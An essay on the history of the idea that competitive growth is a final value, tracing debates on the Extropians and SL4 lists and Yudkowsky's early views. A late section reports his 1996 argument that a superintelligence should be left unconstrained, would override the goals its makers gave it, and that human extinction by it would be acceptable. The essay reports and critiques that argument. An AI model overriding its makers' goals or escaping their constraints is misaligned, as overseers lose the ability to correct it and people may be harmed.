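# Competitive growth as a goal: the idea and its influence on early AI safety

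## What does it mean to treat competitive growth as the goal?

To treat competitive growth as the goal is to believe that the long-term future goes well as long as intelligence, complexity or life keeps growing and competing, whatever the winners value. People argued over this idea in the 1990s on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for those who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Several founders of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, wrote there, and much of their early work was a reaction against the idea.

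Suppose someone has to choose between two futures. In the first, ten million healthy people live on a single planet and like their lives. Their population and technology change little for a million years. In the second, our descendants spread from star to star and redesign themselves whenever it helps them outgrow their neighbours. After ten thousand years they have no faces, families or music, and nobody can say whether they feel anything. They also know far more than we do, vastly outnumber us, and are still expanding.

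Two people could both pick the expanding future and agree about very little else, because growth can matter to them in quite different ways.

### Four claims about growth

Philosophers say a thing has final value if it is good for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is good for what it brings about. The usual examples are happiness for final value and money for instrumental value. Whether someone would still want growth if it brought nothing else shows which kind of value they see in it.

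The most modest claim is that growth is a sign of value. A nurse weighs a baby because weight gain usually goes with health, and a growing civilisation may likewise have free and capable members. But growth can also happen without anything good, as it does in a tumour. Anyone who likes growth only as a sign should therefore lose interest in the expanding future if they learn that its inhabitants feel nothing.

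Growth can also be a means to something else, usually survival. Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline of early writing on AI risk, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes an argument of this kind from the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec wrote that sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve or an asteroid will hit the Earth. A bigger and more competent culture copes better with such dangers, and the larger ones come less often, so a culture that grows fast enough has some chance of surviving forever. The arithmetic is sound if growth reduces the risk fast enough. With a constant 1 per cent risk of extinction every century, the chance of lasting a thousand centuries is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about one in 23,000, and the chance of lasting forever is zero. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and growth halves it each century, all the future risks add up to only 2 per cent,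 and the culture has about a 98 per cent chance of never dying out. That result depends on the assumed halving, however, and Moravec thought that one product of growth, intelligent machines, threatened our existence. Someone who wants growth for the sake of safety also has no reason to object to the small planet if it can make itself safe in some other way.

A stronger claim is that growth is one of several things that are valuable in themselves. On this view, discovery or expansion adds value to a future even if it makes nobody safer or happier. Friendship and pleasure also add value, so anyone choosing between futures has to weigh them against growth. People who hold this view could prefer either of the two futures.

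The boldest claim is that growth is the only final value, so happiness, music and everything else matter only as far as they contribute to it. In 1970 the statistician I. J. Good described a case that tests this claim, in a passage Muehlhauser also quotes. Good imagined machines taking over and humans dying out. The machines' society might continue in a complex and interesting way, but Good thought it would be pointless if machines cannot be conscious, because no one would be there to be interested. He put the value of such a world at zero, which he considered better than many human societies, since most of their people had lived in misery. If growing complexity is all that matters, Good's machine world is a success. A reader who shares his reaction has rejected that claim, though not the other three.

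### What is supposed to grow

People who favour growth also disagree about what should grow. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, in *Progress* (1857), complained that his contemporaries used the word "progress" for a nation's population and territory, the quantity of its goods, their quality, and the tools used to make them. Later writers have added intelligence, energy use and the supply of new ideas. Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropians, combined several of these in one word, "extropy", meaning roughly the extent of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve.

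These quantities can grow separately, although they have often risen together in human history and so are easy to treat as one thing. Bacteria in a flask multiply without having new ideas. A wildfire uses more and more energy until the fuel runs out. A coral reef is very complex but produces no mathematics. If the people on the small planet kept their numbers and energy use level but went on producing new mathematics, their civilisation would also be growing by one of these measures, and the choice between the two futures would look different. People therefore can't follow an instruction to maximise growth until they know which measure to use, and choosing the measure raises most of the same questions about values.

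### Selection, and the two rival views

In biology, the fitness of a type of organism is roughly how many descendants it leaves on average, compared with its rivals in the same environment. Selection is the process by which fitter types become a larger share of the population. It requires only that things copy themselves and differ in ways that are inherited and affect how many copies there are. Genes meet these conditions, and to some degree so do firms, habits and computer programs.

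A small difference in growth rate can eventually make a rare trait common. Suppose that one colonist in a thousand cares nothing for music and puts the saved effort into raising 1 per cent more descendants per generation, who inherit the same indifference. After 1,000 generations, this lineage has grown about 21,000 times more than the music lovers and makes up some 95 per cent of the population. This is a selection effect, in which whatever spreads or survives best becomes common, whether or not anyone wants it to. The example assumes that music brings no advantage of its own, that the 1 per cent gap never closes and that nobody intervenes. All three assumptions are disputable.

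On the competitive-growth view, continued growth, evolution or competition is good in itself, or is the best guide to what is good. Someone who holds this view can accept the loss of the music fairly easily, since the lineage that won has shown its worth by winning. On the value-preservation view, the future goes well only if the agents who shape it carry forward human values, including our ways of revising them. Something went wrong, on this view, if the music mattered and nothing as good replaced it, however large the population became.

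Both camps can want a great deal of growth, but they disagree about a future in which growth continues while the things people care about disappear. The claim that growth is a means to survival belongs to neither camp. Someone who counts growth as one good among several can still hold that human values decide how much it is worth.

People can preserve their values and still let them change. Someone who opposed slavery in 1800 could want that concern to last without wanting everyone to keep all the other opinions of 1800. People change their values by arguing, meeting strangers, and noticing that two of their principles conflict, and most of us are glad of at least some of those changes. The music lovers in the example were outbred without ever changing their minds. This kind of value drift (change in what agents care about over time) worries people on the preservation side because no one's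 reasons played any part in it.

In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes a version of this position from well before the mailing lists. Jonathan Glover wrote in 1984 that only some features of human nature are worth preserving, especially those that contribute to self-expression, certain kinds of relationships and the development of our understanding, and that technology may extend some of them. Glover's list is open to argument, but preserving the values on it does not require the small, unchanging planet, which someone with those values could well find stifling.

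### From Spencer to the space age

The belief that growth has a direction, and that the direction is good, is much older than the Extropians. Spencer wanted to define progress without mentioning human happiness. He started from embryos, which begin as uniform matter and divide into increasingly distinct parts, and held that the same change from the homogeneous to the heterogeneous occurred in the solar system, the Earth's crust, societies and the arts. In 1857 he admitted that the fossil evidence was too patchy to show whether life as a whole had changed this way. To argue that human beings had, he relied partly on a worthless ranking of races by leg length and skull shape. Even if he had proved that things grow more varied, his argument gives no reason to think that more varied things are better.

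The biologist Julian Huxley made the value judgement openly in *UNESCO Its Purpose and Its Philosophy* (1946), writing that humanity's destiny was "to realise the maximum progress in the minimum time". He thought most evolutionary trends, such as the one that produced the horse, were specialisations leading to a dead end, so he did not favour whatever won. For him, progress meant more complexity, more control over the environment and greater mental powers, and in humans, above all, a better understanding of things worth having for their own sake. The philosopher G. E. Moore and Huxley's own grandfather, T. H. Huxley, had already denied that evolution could settle what is good. In the 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, Huxley compared humanity to a managing director appointed without warning to run the business of evolution.

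J. D. Bernal wrote about space colonies and bionic implants in 1929, and in 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines above a certain level of complexity could build machines more complex than themselves. The Extropians read the next generation of such writers. *Extropian Principles reading list* (More, 1997) included Moravec's *Mind Children* and Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* among its ten main books. Lower on the list were the physicist Freeman Dyson, and Ilya Prigogine and Stuart Kauffman on how order arises in nature. The list also included Ayn Rand and the free-market economists David Friedman and Julian Simon. Biologists and market economists both describe spontaneous order, which arises from many independent choices without a central plan, and a reader who admired it in markets could easily come to trust it in evolution.

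### The two mailing lists

More and a collaborator who wrote as Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) dates the Extropians email list to 1991. According to Bostrom, the pair founded the Extropy Institute, the organisation behind the list, in 1992. A reporter for The Observer (1995) found members packed into a flat in Culver City, California, and described a loose group of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians who celebrated "boundless growth".

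Bostrom names Alexander Chislenko, Hal Finney, the economist Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, among the list's more thoughtful regulars in the mid-1990s. Other well-known members included Bostrom himself, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo (both known for early designs of digital money), and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped found the first institute devoted to AI safety. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited a wider circle, including Good, Moravec and Dyson, to comment on the writer Vernor Vinge's forecast that superhuman intelligence would soon end the human era. Those invited may not all have taken part, but the invitations show whose opinions the regulars wanted.

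Boyd Kane's searchable archive of the list, which he describes in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, at first held about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or around 45 a day. Kane later added extropy-chat, which replaced the original list in the early 2000s after technical trouble, bringing the total to 256,000 messages over twenty years. Public archiving began only in the summer of 1996, when the list moved to a new server, as More mentioned at the time in a message headed *The Extropian Principles*. Muehlhauser reports that subscribers had agreed to keep the earlier discussions private. Anyone who wants to know what Extropians thought in the first five years therefore has to rely on the magazine and people's memories.

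SL4 was smaller and narrower. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first email to 6 February 2000, a few months before Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was founded. SL4 stands for "Shock Level Four", a level on Yudkowsky's scale of how much future technology a person could take in stride. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, he explained that somebody at level two could think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". Members discussed superintelligence, an intellect far more capable than any human in nearly every field, and the risk that it might destroy humanity. By October 2000, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel were trading comments there on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed so that its goals benefit humanity and continue to do so.

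Moderators kept SL4 to advanced topics. In a 2002 notice headed *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky called it a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" one. He also thanked the Extropy Institute for lending its chat server, and according to the SL4 website, many of the same people used both groups' chat rooms. SL4 faded after Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006 and Yudkowsky started the forum LessWrong in 2009. By 2011 the list was nearly inactive.

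The two views clashed on SL4 in the autumn of 2004, after Bostrom announced there that he had finished an essay on how evolution might lead "upward" to a terrible place. One member, Sebastian Hagen, was not worried by the idea of minds that had given up play and pleasure. He said that turning himself into an all-work-and-no-fun mind might be among the first things he did after becoming an upload, a working computer copy of a human mind. He also asked what right anyone had to declare a society of such minds morally worthless without being able to understand it. Michael Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, answered that this cheerful attitude was exactly what alarmed him, because it would end by filling the universe with "selfish replicators". Wilson did not oppose change, and took comfort in how far minds could improve without losing conscious experience, even if they never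 became as efficient as minds that lacked it. He asked what the hurry was if competition could be dealt with.

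## What did the Extropians mean by extropy, and was it to be maximised?

The Extropians used the word "extropy" for what they thought should keep growing. Max More wrote and kept revising the group's statement of shared values, the Extropian Principles. His 1996 definition made extropy look like a quantity that somebody could add up, but by 2003 he was calling it a metaphor.

### From a measure to a metaphor

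In version 2.6 of the Principles (January 1996), More defined extropy as "a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth". Extropianism was the philosophy of seeking to increase it. A newcomer could fairly read this as an instruction to increase eight quantities. The rest of the document made that reading easier, because More described a long progression from mindless matter through instinct to conscious thought and wanted Extropians to "sustain and quicken" it.

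More posted this version to the list on 25 July 1996. The next day a member named Lyle Burkhead asked what the units were, and why anyone should want more of these things even if someone could measure them. He could see the point of more intelligence, vitality and opportunity, but not why people should seek more experience of any kind whatsoever. He was also unsure whether wanting diversity meant opposing the blending of cultures, and he asked whether the need to raise eight quantities was now supposed to settle an Extropian's logic, ethics and aesthetics.

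Until people agree on how much each quality counts, they can't say which of two societies has more extropy, unless one is ahead on every quality. Suppose a clever but uniform society scores 8 for intelligence and 2 for diversity, while a more varied one scores 5 and 6. If both qualities count equally, the varied society has more extropy, by 11 to 10. If intelligence counts double, the clever society has more, by 18 to 16.

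Other members quickly conceded this. Tim Freeman said that More shouldn't claim to measure things without a procedure that produces a number, and that he was really "peddling a value system", much as the religious right had its family values. Kurt Rongey called the definition "a sales pitch for an attitude" and was happy to accept it as one.

In his answer of 27 July, More readily gave up the word "measure", explaining that some parts of extropy might be exactly measurable but that the whole was not. He suggested calling extropy an "extent", which a person or a culture could have. A reporter for The Observer had described extropy as the opposite of entropy, but More said he had never meant this exactly, in the sense used in either physics or information theory. He also shortened the list to six qualities. He added "personal" before "growth" because Burkhead had taken it to mean economic growth,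 and dropped "energy" because it had meant mainly personal energy, which "vitality" already covered.

Max More also removed "experience" because it was too vague. He had meant experience "of extropic kinds", and he saw that saying so would make the definition partly circular. Other items on the list have the same problem. A warehouse full of random digits holds a lot of information, and every new strain of influenza adds to the diversity of life. To exclude these, More would have to specify good kinds of information and diversity, which would require a standard of goodness independent of extropy.

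More's remarks on culture suggest that he had a standard other than survival. He told Burkhead that he would be disturbed to see one culture flourish while all the others vanished, except in the unlikely event that effective rational criticism had eliminated them. He therefore cared how cultures disappeared, whereas someone who admired whatever survived would not need that exception. The exception fits better with the value-preservation view, which distinguishes between changing one's mind and being outnumbered.

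Sandberg doubted that extropy was a thing. He saw it as a process, and did not count anything static as extropy. He thought it was too early to quantify, since complexity theorists were still struggling to define complexity. He also disliked talk of intelligence as if it were a golden liquid in the brain that one could top up.

In version 3.0, from 1998, More dropped diversity and opportunity as well, and added order and a capacity for improvement. He also stated that Extropians do not pursue technological advance for its own sake. He thanked Bostrom, among others, for comments on the drafts. The last major change came in version 3.11, *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003), where he asked readers to treat extropy "only as a metaphor" for everything that contributes to our flourishing, not as a real entity or force.

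| Version | What extropy is | Whose extropy | Qualities listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 (January 1996) | a measure | not specified | intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, growth |
| More's proposal (July 1996) | an extent | a person or culture | intelligence, information, vitality, diversity, opportunity, personal growth |
| 3.0 (1998) | an extent | any system | intelligence, information, order, vitality, capacity for improvement |
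| 3.11 (2003) | an extent, and a metaphor | a living or organisational system | intelligence, functional order, vitality, capacity and drive for improvement |

The metaphor predates 2003. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, quoted it from the Extropians' website, though there it stood for the attitudes of people who want to overcome human limits through technology. The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* described extropy as a metaphor in one sentence and as a measure two sentences later.

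The 2003 wording changes what kind of value extropy can have. If the word stands for whatever contributes to flourishing, then flourishing is the final value and extropy is only instrumental. A rise in intelligence that made everyone miserable would not count as a gain. But More kept the list of qualities alongside the metaphor and didn't say which should take priority when they conflict. For example, a brilliant, orderly and vigorous civilisation whose members get nothing out of life has plenty of extropy by the list but very little by the metaphor.

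### Order that nobody designed

Of the five principles in version 2.6, spontaneous order had the most to do with competition. Eric Watt Forste, another member, traced the idea mainly to the economist F. A. Hayek. *Order Without Orderers* (More, 1991), an essay for *Extropy* magazine, gave the fullest Extropian account. Its basic claim is that such order emerges when many separate elements follow the right kind of rules.

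According to More, the rules in a market are private property rights. A good baker may be unable to explain how she judges her dough, but the price of her bread still conveys some of what she knows to strangers. A central planner would need people to put such knowledge into words, which they cannot do, and the economy would have changed by the time the figures arrived. In evolution, the rules are those of physics and the genetic system. More also described the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on their neighbours. Its few simple rules produce shapes that move and multiply, although the rules don't specify those shapes.

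More did not think that spontaneous, or unplanned, order was always better. He pointed out, for example, that no one should wait for a paper to write itself. He thought spontaneous orders had no purpose of their own, although people could pursue countless purposes within them. He presented spontaneous order as a constraint on how transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond human limits, should pursue their goals. He also considered it essential to boundless expansion, but neither role makes it valuable for its own sake.

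More did not address a difference between his two main examples, markets and natural selection. In his market, nobody may rob, defraud or kill a competitor, but natural selection has no such rule and has produced many parasites. Admiring markets because people in them deal by consent is therefore not a reason to admire evolution. Anyone who admires both because they create order without a designer still has to explain what is good about that order.

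Goertzel raised a version of this problem on the list in July 1996. He asked whether the State was also a spontaneous order, since it had emerged just as thought patterns emerge in a neural network, and he said that free markets seemed to drift towards monopoly. Freeman replied that the claim was that if things keep reorganising and competing among themselves, the resulting order is likely to be "good" in some sense. He thought states last too long and face too little competition for this to work, since most Americans have never seriously considered living anywhere else.

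Goertzel found this a funny claim. He thought Freeman was calling a pattern good because a society would settle into it from many starting points. For the claim to make sense, he argued, Freeman would have to define "good" some other way and then show that competition tends to produce it. He added that some stable patterns are bad, such as delusions that persist in a single mind. His objection applies to anyone who treats competition as the best guide to value. Freeman could have answered it by naming what good order does for people, such as making them richer or freer. But then those benefits would be the test of value, and competition would be a means to them that might sometimes fail.

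In August, a member called Sarah Marr asked More whether he was calling orders spontaneous only when Extropians liked them. More said no, and added that not every spontaneous order was good from an extropic point of view. Marr asked why the phrase was then used for a blanket "good thing". Daugherty (1996), in *Spontaneous Order*, objected more forcefully on different grounds, arguing that all real governments are spontaneous orders because every planner's plans collide with other people's. He said that even the Soviet Union was really a web of unplanned corruption and gangsterism.

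On 19 August More announced that Spontaneous Order would no longer be a principle, a change he had been considering for over a year. He thought that few people understood it without a good deal of theory, and that it might suggest Extropians liked all spontaneous orders and their results. Self-Ownership was to replace it, but when version 3.0 appeared, the principles in this area were Open Society and Self-Direction, which both concern what people may do and say.

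There was also some confusion over whether the idea covered nature or only society. Jeff Dee joined the discussion in September and said that the phrase had first made him think of evolution and complexity theory, but he had the impression that Extropians used it mostly for social arrangements. He suggested broadening it. Sandberg replied that the social use merely drew the most messages, and gave the brain as another example, since its complexity grows out of the interaction of a few hundred chemical factors. Max More agreed that evolution, brains and computing all counted. Dee's mistake was understandable, because although Version 2.6 listed biological evolution among the examples, its one-line summary of the principle mentioned only "social coordination processes".

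The broad use made it easy to go from praising free exchange to praising evolution. More removed the most obvious place where a reader could do so when he dropped the principle, but he kept the language of evolutionary progress elsewhere in the document.

### Is complexity good in itself?

The clearest statement on the list of something like growth as a final value came from Sandberg, during an argument about ecology. On 3 February 1997, in a message headed *Re: Coming Ecological Catastrophe*, he wrote that in his personal ethics complex, diverse systems were "a fundamental good". He admitted that this basis was completely arbitrary, but said that it worked quite well.

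Sandberg concluded that a biosphere is very valuable, so he should not do anything that reduces its diversity in the long run, and he should try to persuade others to think the same. He also wanted to extend the biosphere to the entire universe, which he said made Extropians very radical environmentalists. Not all of them shared his ethical system, since "we seem to have a free market for ethics", but he thought most would agree that extropic systems are valuable. They argued hotly about methods, ranging from free markets to "fiat by nanotechnological superiority".

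Valuing complexity in this way is different from valuing whatever wins a competition. If one type of organism outcompeted all others and filled the galaxy with near-identical copies of itself, Sandberg would have to count the result as a loss.

The next day Bostrom (1997), in *Anders Sandberg's Value System*, asked what it meant to say that the system "works", and whether Sandberg was judging it by another value system that wasn't arbitrary. If he was, then complexity wasn't fundamental. If he wasn't, he was judging complexity by its own standard, and any other value could be justified in the same way.

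Sandberg replied within hours that most moral codes overlap because functioning societies tend to evolve similar rules. Almost every code, he wrote, recommends kindness and forbids killing and stealing. He was surprised that he could deduce many of the usual rules, such as the one against killing, from the value of complexity alone. He took this as a sign that his system would fit with ordinary morality and needed few assumptions, though he granted that "diversity" was still somewhat arbitrary.

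The reply is fair, but it means he was checking complexity against ordinary morality. The deduction about killing also depends on the facts. A human brain is extremely complex, so destroying one is normally a loss. But if a killer could use the victim's resources to build two richer minds, the killing would seem justified by the same value. Someone who still objected would be relying on a belief that individual people matter, which doesn't follow from valuing complexity alone.

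Bostrom had also passed on, with a smiley, a theory from the philosopher David Pearce, who wanted to abolish suffering through biotechnology. Pearce suggested that Sandberg's dopamine pathways were so active that he almost never suffered. On this theory, boredom was the closest Sandberg came to suffering, so he saw it as evil, and he saw complexity as the supreme good because it was the opposite of the monotony that causes boredom. Sandberg replied "Touché!" He did consider boredom one of the greatest evils in the universe, and he gave it as one reason he had become a transhumanist.

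Sandberg was more cautious two days later, after another member, Robert Schrader, offered himself as a counterexample. Schrader also tended to see boredom as an evil, but he had to take supplements to keep his dopamine up. Sandberg now thought that the aversion to boredom might have cognitive or aesthetic causes.

Pearce's theory was a joke about brain chemistry, and a belief can be true whatever chemicals helped to cause it. Still, the theory raises the serious question of whether complexity matters only because monotony is boring. If so, what matters is how life feels to someone, and complexity is only a means to an end. In a message about the minds of the far future, Sandberg supposed that a superintelligence would want to regulate how easily its subordinate minds became bored, so that one of them could happily catalogue every star in the galaxy. Monotony would not harm that mind. Anyone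 who still thinks its life is missing something has a reason to value variety besides avoiding boredom.

Sandberg's message reminded Yudkowsky, then seventeen, of an ethical system he had once tried. In *Ethical Groundings*, Yudkowsky (1997) summarised it as "The basic good is new ideas." He reasoned that two copies of a piece of information are probably worth no more than one, so value comes from adding something new. He now proposed new ideas as the definition of extropy "as a substance". The system favoured individualism, critical thinking, science, science fiction and above all ways of raising intelligence, which struck him as very Extropian. His own goal was now the Singularity, which he expected to reveal the meaning of life.

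Yudkowsky called an ecology "essentially valueless" and said he would happily destroy a biosphere that supported no sentient life to save one human being. He gave two reasons. The first was that a brain is far more complex than an ecology. Sandberg could accept this without changing his values, because it is a claim about how much complexity each thing has. The second was that ecologies aren't conscious, and Yudkowsky strongly suspected that whatever makes life meaningful requires consciousness or something like it. This is a disagreement about values, and it would remain however complex the ecology was. Yudkowsky's view here is close to that of I. J. Good, who saw no point in a complex society of machines with nobody there to be interested.

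Counting new ideas also has odd implications for growth. A trillion people who all think the same thoughts would count for no more than one of them, so someone who holds this view could prefer a small planet whose mathematicians keep producing new ideas to a crowded galaxy of people who think alike.

Another member had suggested that Sandberg's ethic might be near the starting point for an Extropian attitude to nature. In *An extropian ethic (was Ecology)*, Lee Daniel Crocker (1997) thought Sandberg's ethic unnecessary. He accepted that values cannot be derived from facts alone, so he began with a single value, the continuation of his own consciousness. He argued that he needs resources to survive and that these are finite, so competition is inevitable. Other complex forms will evolve to use those resources at his expense if they can, and he must learn how they work to defend himself. He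 valued biodiversity because diverse forms teach him more than uniform ones. He also held that property rights and free trade allocate scarce resources best, and that trade requires freedom and benevolence.

This makes growth and diversity instrumental for each person separately, and the reasoning can fail. Crocker ruled out force except in self-defence. But if he became so capable that other people could teach him nothing and had nothing to trade, his starting point would no longer give him any reason to leave them in peace, and he would need some other reason to care about them.

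### For oneself or for the world?

Five years later, people on the list were still arguing over what the Principles committed anyone to. In February 2002 Mike Lorrey insisted that rights were objective, like physical law. Finney pointed out that the word "rights" did not appear in the Principles. Sandberg thought the Principles described what was desirable without laying down ethical axioms. Finney wondered whether a way to judge how desirable different outcomes are wasn't already an ethical framework. Samantha Atkins objected that nobody had criteria for what counted as an increase in extropy.

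Finney then asked whether Extropians seek to maximise their own extropy or the whole world's, a question he thought the list had never explored much. Suppose an Extropian could harm someone without getting caught, raising his own extropy by three and lowering the victim's by five. He should do it if the goal is to maximise his own extropy, but not if it is to maximise the world's. Finney believed that most members cared about more than their own benefit and wanted as many people as possible to have these opportunities. He was less sure that many would sacrifice themselves to raise the world's total.

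Both readings had appeared on the list before. In 1996 Rongey praised Extropianism as a catalyst for the individual and said he grew suspicious whenever anyone pushed for an Extropian society. When a member asked in 1997 what people were doing to increase the extropy in their own lives, Sandberg replied that he had decided to be happy and had taken up ninjutsu. But Sandberg also wanted to spread the biosphere across the universe.

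Sandberg replied to Finney that he was "not even sure 'maximizing extropy' has any meaning." Extropy might be a quality that has no amount, or something individual that can't be compared between people. If so, Finney's sum of plus three and minus five has no answer, because the numbers don't measure the same thing.

Sandberg still wanted some way to compare extropy. A universe with more beings who strive to expand their potential seemed to him more extropic than one with fewer. He also suggested asking how much of their resources people would pay to increase their extropy. But what people would pay depends on their wealth. Suppose a rich person who owns 1,000 coins would pay 100 for some improvement, and a poor person who owns 10 would pay 5. The rich person offers twenty times as much money but only a tenth of their wealth, while the poor person offers half. Neither the amount nor the share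 shows who would gain more from the improvement, or how much extropy either person already has.

He also explained why the Principles could not stand alone. They seem to condemn theft because it is a form of coercion, which undermines self-direction by weakening the connection between people's choices and what happens to them. Sandberg said that Extropians had inherited their belief in self-direction, along with much else, from libertarianism and humanism. They took it for granted that individuals matter, that it is better to be free than unfree, that people should be able to pursue their own goals, and that no one should initiate coercion. As a test, he asked whether the reading list would still make sense beside the Principles if someone replaced Rand, Friedman and Branden with Marx, Lenin and Mao. He added that the Principles already made almost no sense to many Swedes.

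### What liberty ruled out, and what it allowed

These inherited assumptions limited the pursuit of growth. In version 2.6 More had called coercion unacceptable even for the "good of the whole". If a dictator could double the pace of discovery by conscripting every gifted child into a laboratory, someone who simply maximised extropy would have to consider the plan, but More's rule would forbid it however large the gain. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose work both More and Sandberg cited, called this kind of rule a side constraint, because it restricts what people may do in pursuit of any goal.

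The humanism is easiest to see in version 3.0, where More based transhumanist values on "our well being" and described law and government as means to happiness and progress. He didn't treat evolution as a moral authority in that version, writing that it had left people with urges towards hostility and domination that they should try to rise above. Crocker was harsher, calling nature ruthless and cruel and saying he wanted to do better.

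It is hard to say how many members agreed. In 1996 Hanson wondered how far people on the list shared More's attitudes, and outlined a survey that would compare Extropians with outsiders. When More asked if he was offering to run it, Hanson replied that he wouldn't do it all by himself. The claim that most Extropians put liberty and human welfare ahead of growth therefore rests on the Principles and on the impressions of frequent writers such as Finney and Sandberg, who knew the list well. Nobody in these exchanges argued for forcing growth on people who did not want it.

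But a ban on coercion stops only some of the ways competition can destroy what people value. When the colonists who didn't care about music outbred the music lovers, they robbed nobody and broke no promises. An Extropian who loved music could regret the result, but the rule against coercion gave him no grounds to prevent it.

In an essay of September 2000, Goertzel attacked this combination of liberty with indifference to the losers. He shared many of the Extropians' hopes, and was as irritated as they were by governments that restricted experiments on one's own body. But he rejected the alliance of advanced technology with what he called simplistic, uncompassionate libertarianism.

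Goertzel's most alarming evidence was a 1993 exchange between Moravec and the writer Mark Dery. Dery asked about the social and economic effects of robots. Moravec answered that these were largely irrelevant, because people would be left behind like the second stage of a rocket, and that "what really matters in the long run is what's left over". Dery said he wouldn't equate extinct reptiles with people at the bottom of society. "But I would," said Moravec. He was expressing the competitive-growth view with very little softening, though Goertzel allowed that he was playing devil's advocate.

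It is less clear that Moravec spoke for the Extropians. *Mind Children* was on More's reading list, but More warned that including a book did not imply full agreement with it. Goertzel knew that More's ideal posthuman was meant to "exude benevolence", and he saw the conflict between that ideal and Moravec's detachment as both the movement's central weakness and a source of its energy. He complained that the benevolence was oddly understated. He had once suggested on the mailing list that compassion was an ethical universal, and remembered getting some hostile replies and a few refutations in the style of Ayn Rand before everyone returned to their earlier discussion.

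Much of Goertzel's essay is about his friend Alexander Chislenko, who had died earlier that year. Chislenko once told him, only half joking, that air should be metered and that people who couldn't pay for it should be left to suffocate. Yet in person he was always kind, and he helped young researchers without asking for anything in return. Goertzel guessed that Chislenko, who found human relationships confusing, had been relieved to have such a clear-cut creed, and that other Extropians might be too. One friend is weak evidence about the others, as Goertzel partly admitted. The story about the air is better evidence of where a principle can lead a kind person who doesn't check it against his own sense of decency.

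Goertzel ended by imagining cyborg despots who sold air at fifty dollars per cubic metre and quoted old Extropian writings to show that humans were going obsolete anyway. He thought the Extropians were unlikely ever to have such influence. Max More would have objected to the despots, since he opposed coercive power in every version of the Principles. But if they had acquired the air lawfully, a customer who ran out of money would have no claim on them under More's rule against coercion. The customer would have to hope for benevolence, which More described in version 3.0 as a disposition to be helpful and "not as an obligation to sacrifice our interests".

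## Why did Yudkowsky first trust superintelligence to find the right values, and why did he stop?

In his late teens, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people should build a superintelligence as soon as they could and let it work out its own goals. By 2004 he thought this would kill everyone. He still expected superintelligence, but he no longer believed it would discover what is right and do it.

### The argument of December 1996

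A member of the Extropians list who wrote as Twirlip asked why the meaning of life should be the same for every observer. To a person eating dinner, after all, the meaning of a chicken's life is to be food. Yudkowsky replied on 3 December 1996 with a theory of goals. Someone crosses a room to fetch a tissue, wants the tissue in order to blow their nose, and blows their nose to stop an itch. If there is already a tissue at hand, they have no reason to cross the room, so it pays to ask what justifies each goal. The rest of his argument went roughly like this:

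1. Most goals serve other goals. If we trace the reasons back far enough, we reach wants that evolution gave us or that we picked up in childhood, and nothing justifies those.
2. A mind that questions all its goals will therefore look for one that justifies itself and rests on no other. Yudkowsky called this the Meaning of Life.
3. Such a goal depends on nothing else, so it does not depend on who is thinking about it. It holds for every observer.
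4. Humans have not found this goal, but a much greater mind would question all its goals as a matter of course and could find it. In the meantime, our best goal is to build that mind.
5. Once the greater mind finds the goal, it will act on it, whatever other goals its makers gave it.
6. People should therefore build the greater mind and leave it unconstrained. Built-in rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, could backfire badly.

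Yudkowsky compared the self-justifying goal to a First Cause, which would also depend on nothing else. The comparison doesn't show that there is only one such goal. Even if every chain of reasons ends in a goal that justifies itself, different chains may end in different goals.

He also said that if the goal turned out to be an experience such as pleasure, its justification would still apply to everyone. But perhaps each person's pleasure gives only that person a reason to act, in which case the same justification would leave people with different aims. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, made a similar objection to a later version of the argument. Yudkowsky had offered a choice between goals with objective value and no value at all, which left out goals that matter only to the person who has them.

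The claim that the greater mind will act on the goal it finds was weaker still. Yudkowsky wrote that the "Powers", his word for minds far beyond ours, would be ethical if the goal they found could override their built-in ones, but he gave no reason in the message to expect that it could.

### What if life has no meaning?

Yudkowsky admitted that there might be nothing to find. In that case, he wrote in the same message, he did not care, "ethically speaking", if the Powers ground us up for spare atoms. He later worked this attitude into an argument about expected value, which Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed from memory. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and let *B* and *N* be the values of building and not building a superintelligence if it does. If life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero. Then:

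- Expected value of building = *p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × 0
- Expected value of not building = *p* × *N* + (1 − *p*) × 0

The last terms are the same, so they cancel. As long as *p* is above zero, we can act as if life certainly has a meaning. Humans have failed to work out what it is, so we need a superintelligence to tell us. The young Yudkowsky also answered the warning that the machine might exterminate humanity. He argued that either extermination was right, or nothing was right, in which case building the machine could not be wrong.

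The weak point of the argument is its assumption that every outcome has zero value if life has no meaning. A mother who became convinced that the universe has no purpose would still want her children to live. If wants like hers count for anything, survival and extinction are not equally good in a meaningless universe, and the terms don't cancel. Suppose the probability *p* that life has a meaning is 0.9, and that building superintelligence is better by 10 if it does. If life has no meaning, building leads to extinction, which people count as a loss of 1,000. The expected gain from building is then 9 and the expected loss is 100, for a net loss of 91. Objective value and human wants may not belong on one scale, but Yudkowsky had already put them on one when he gave human wants a value of zero.

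### Accepting extinction

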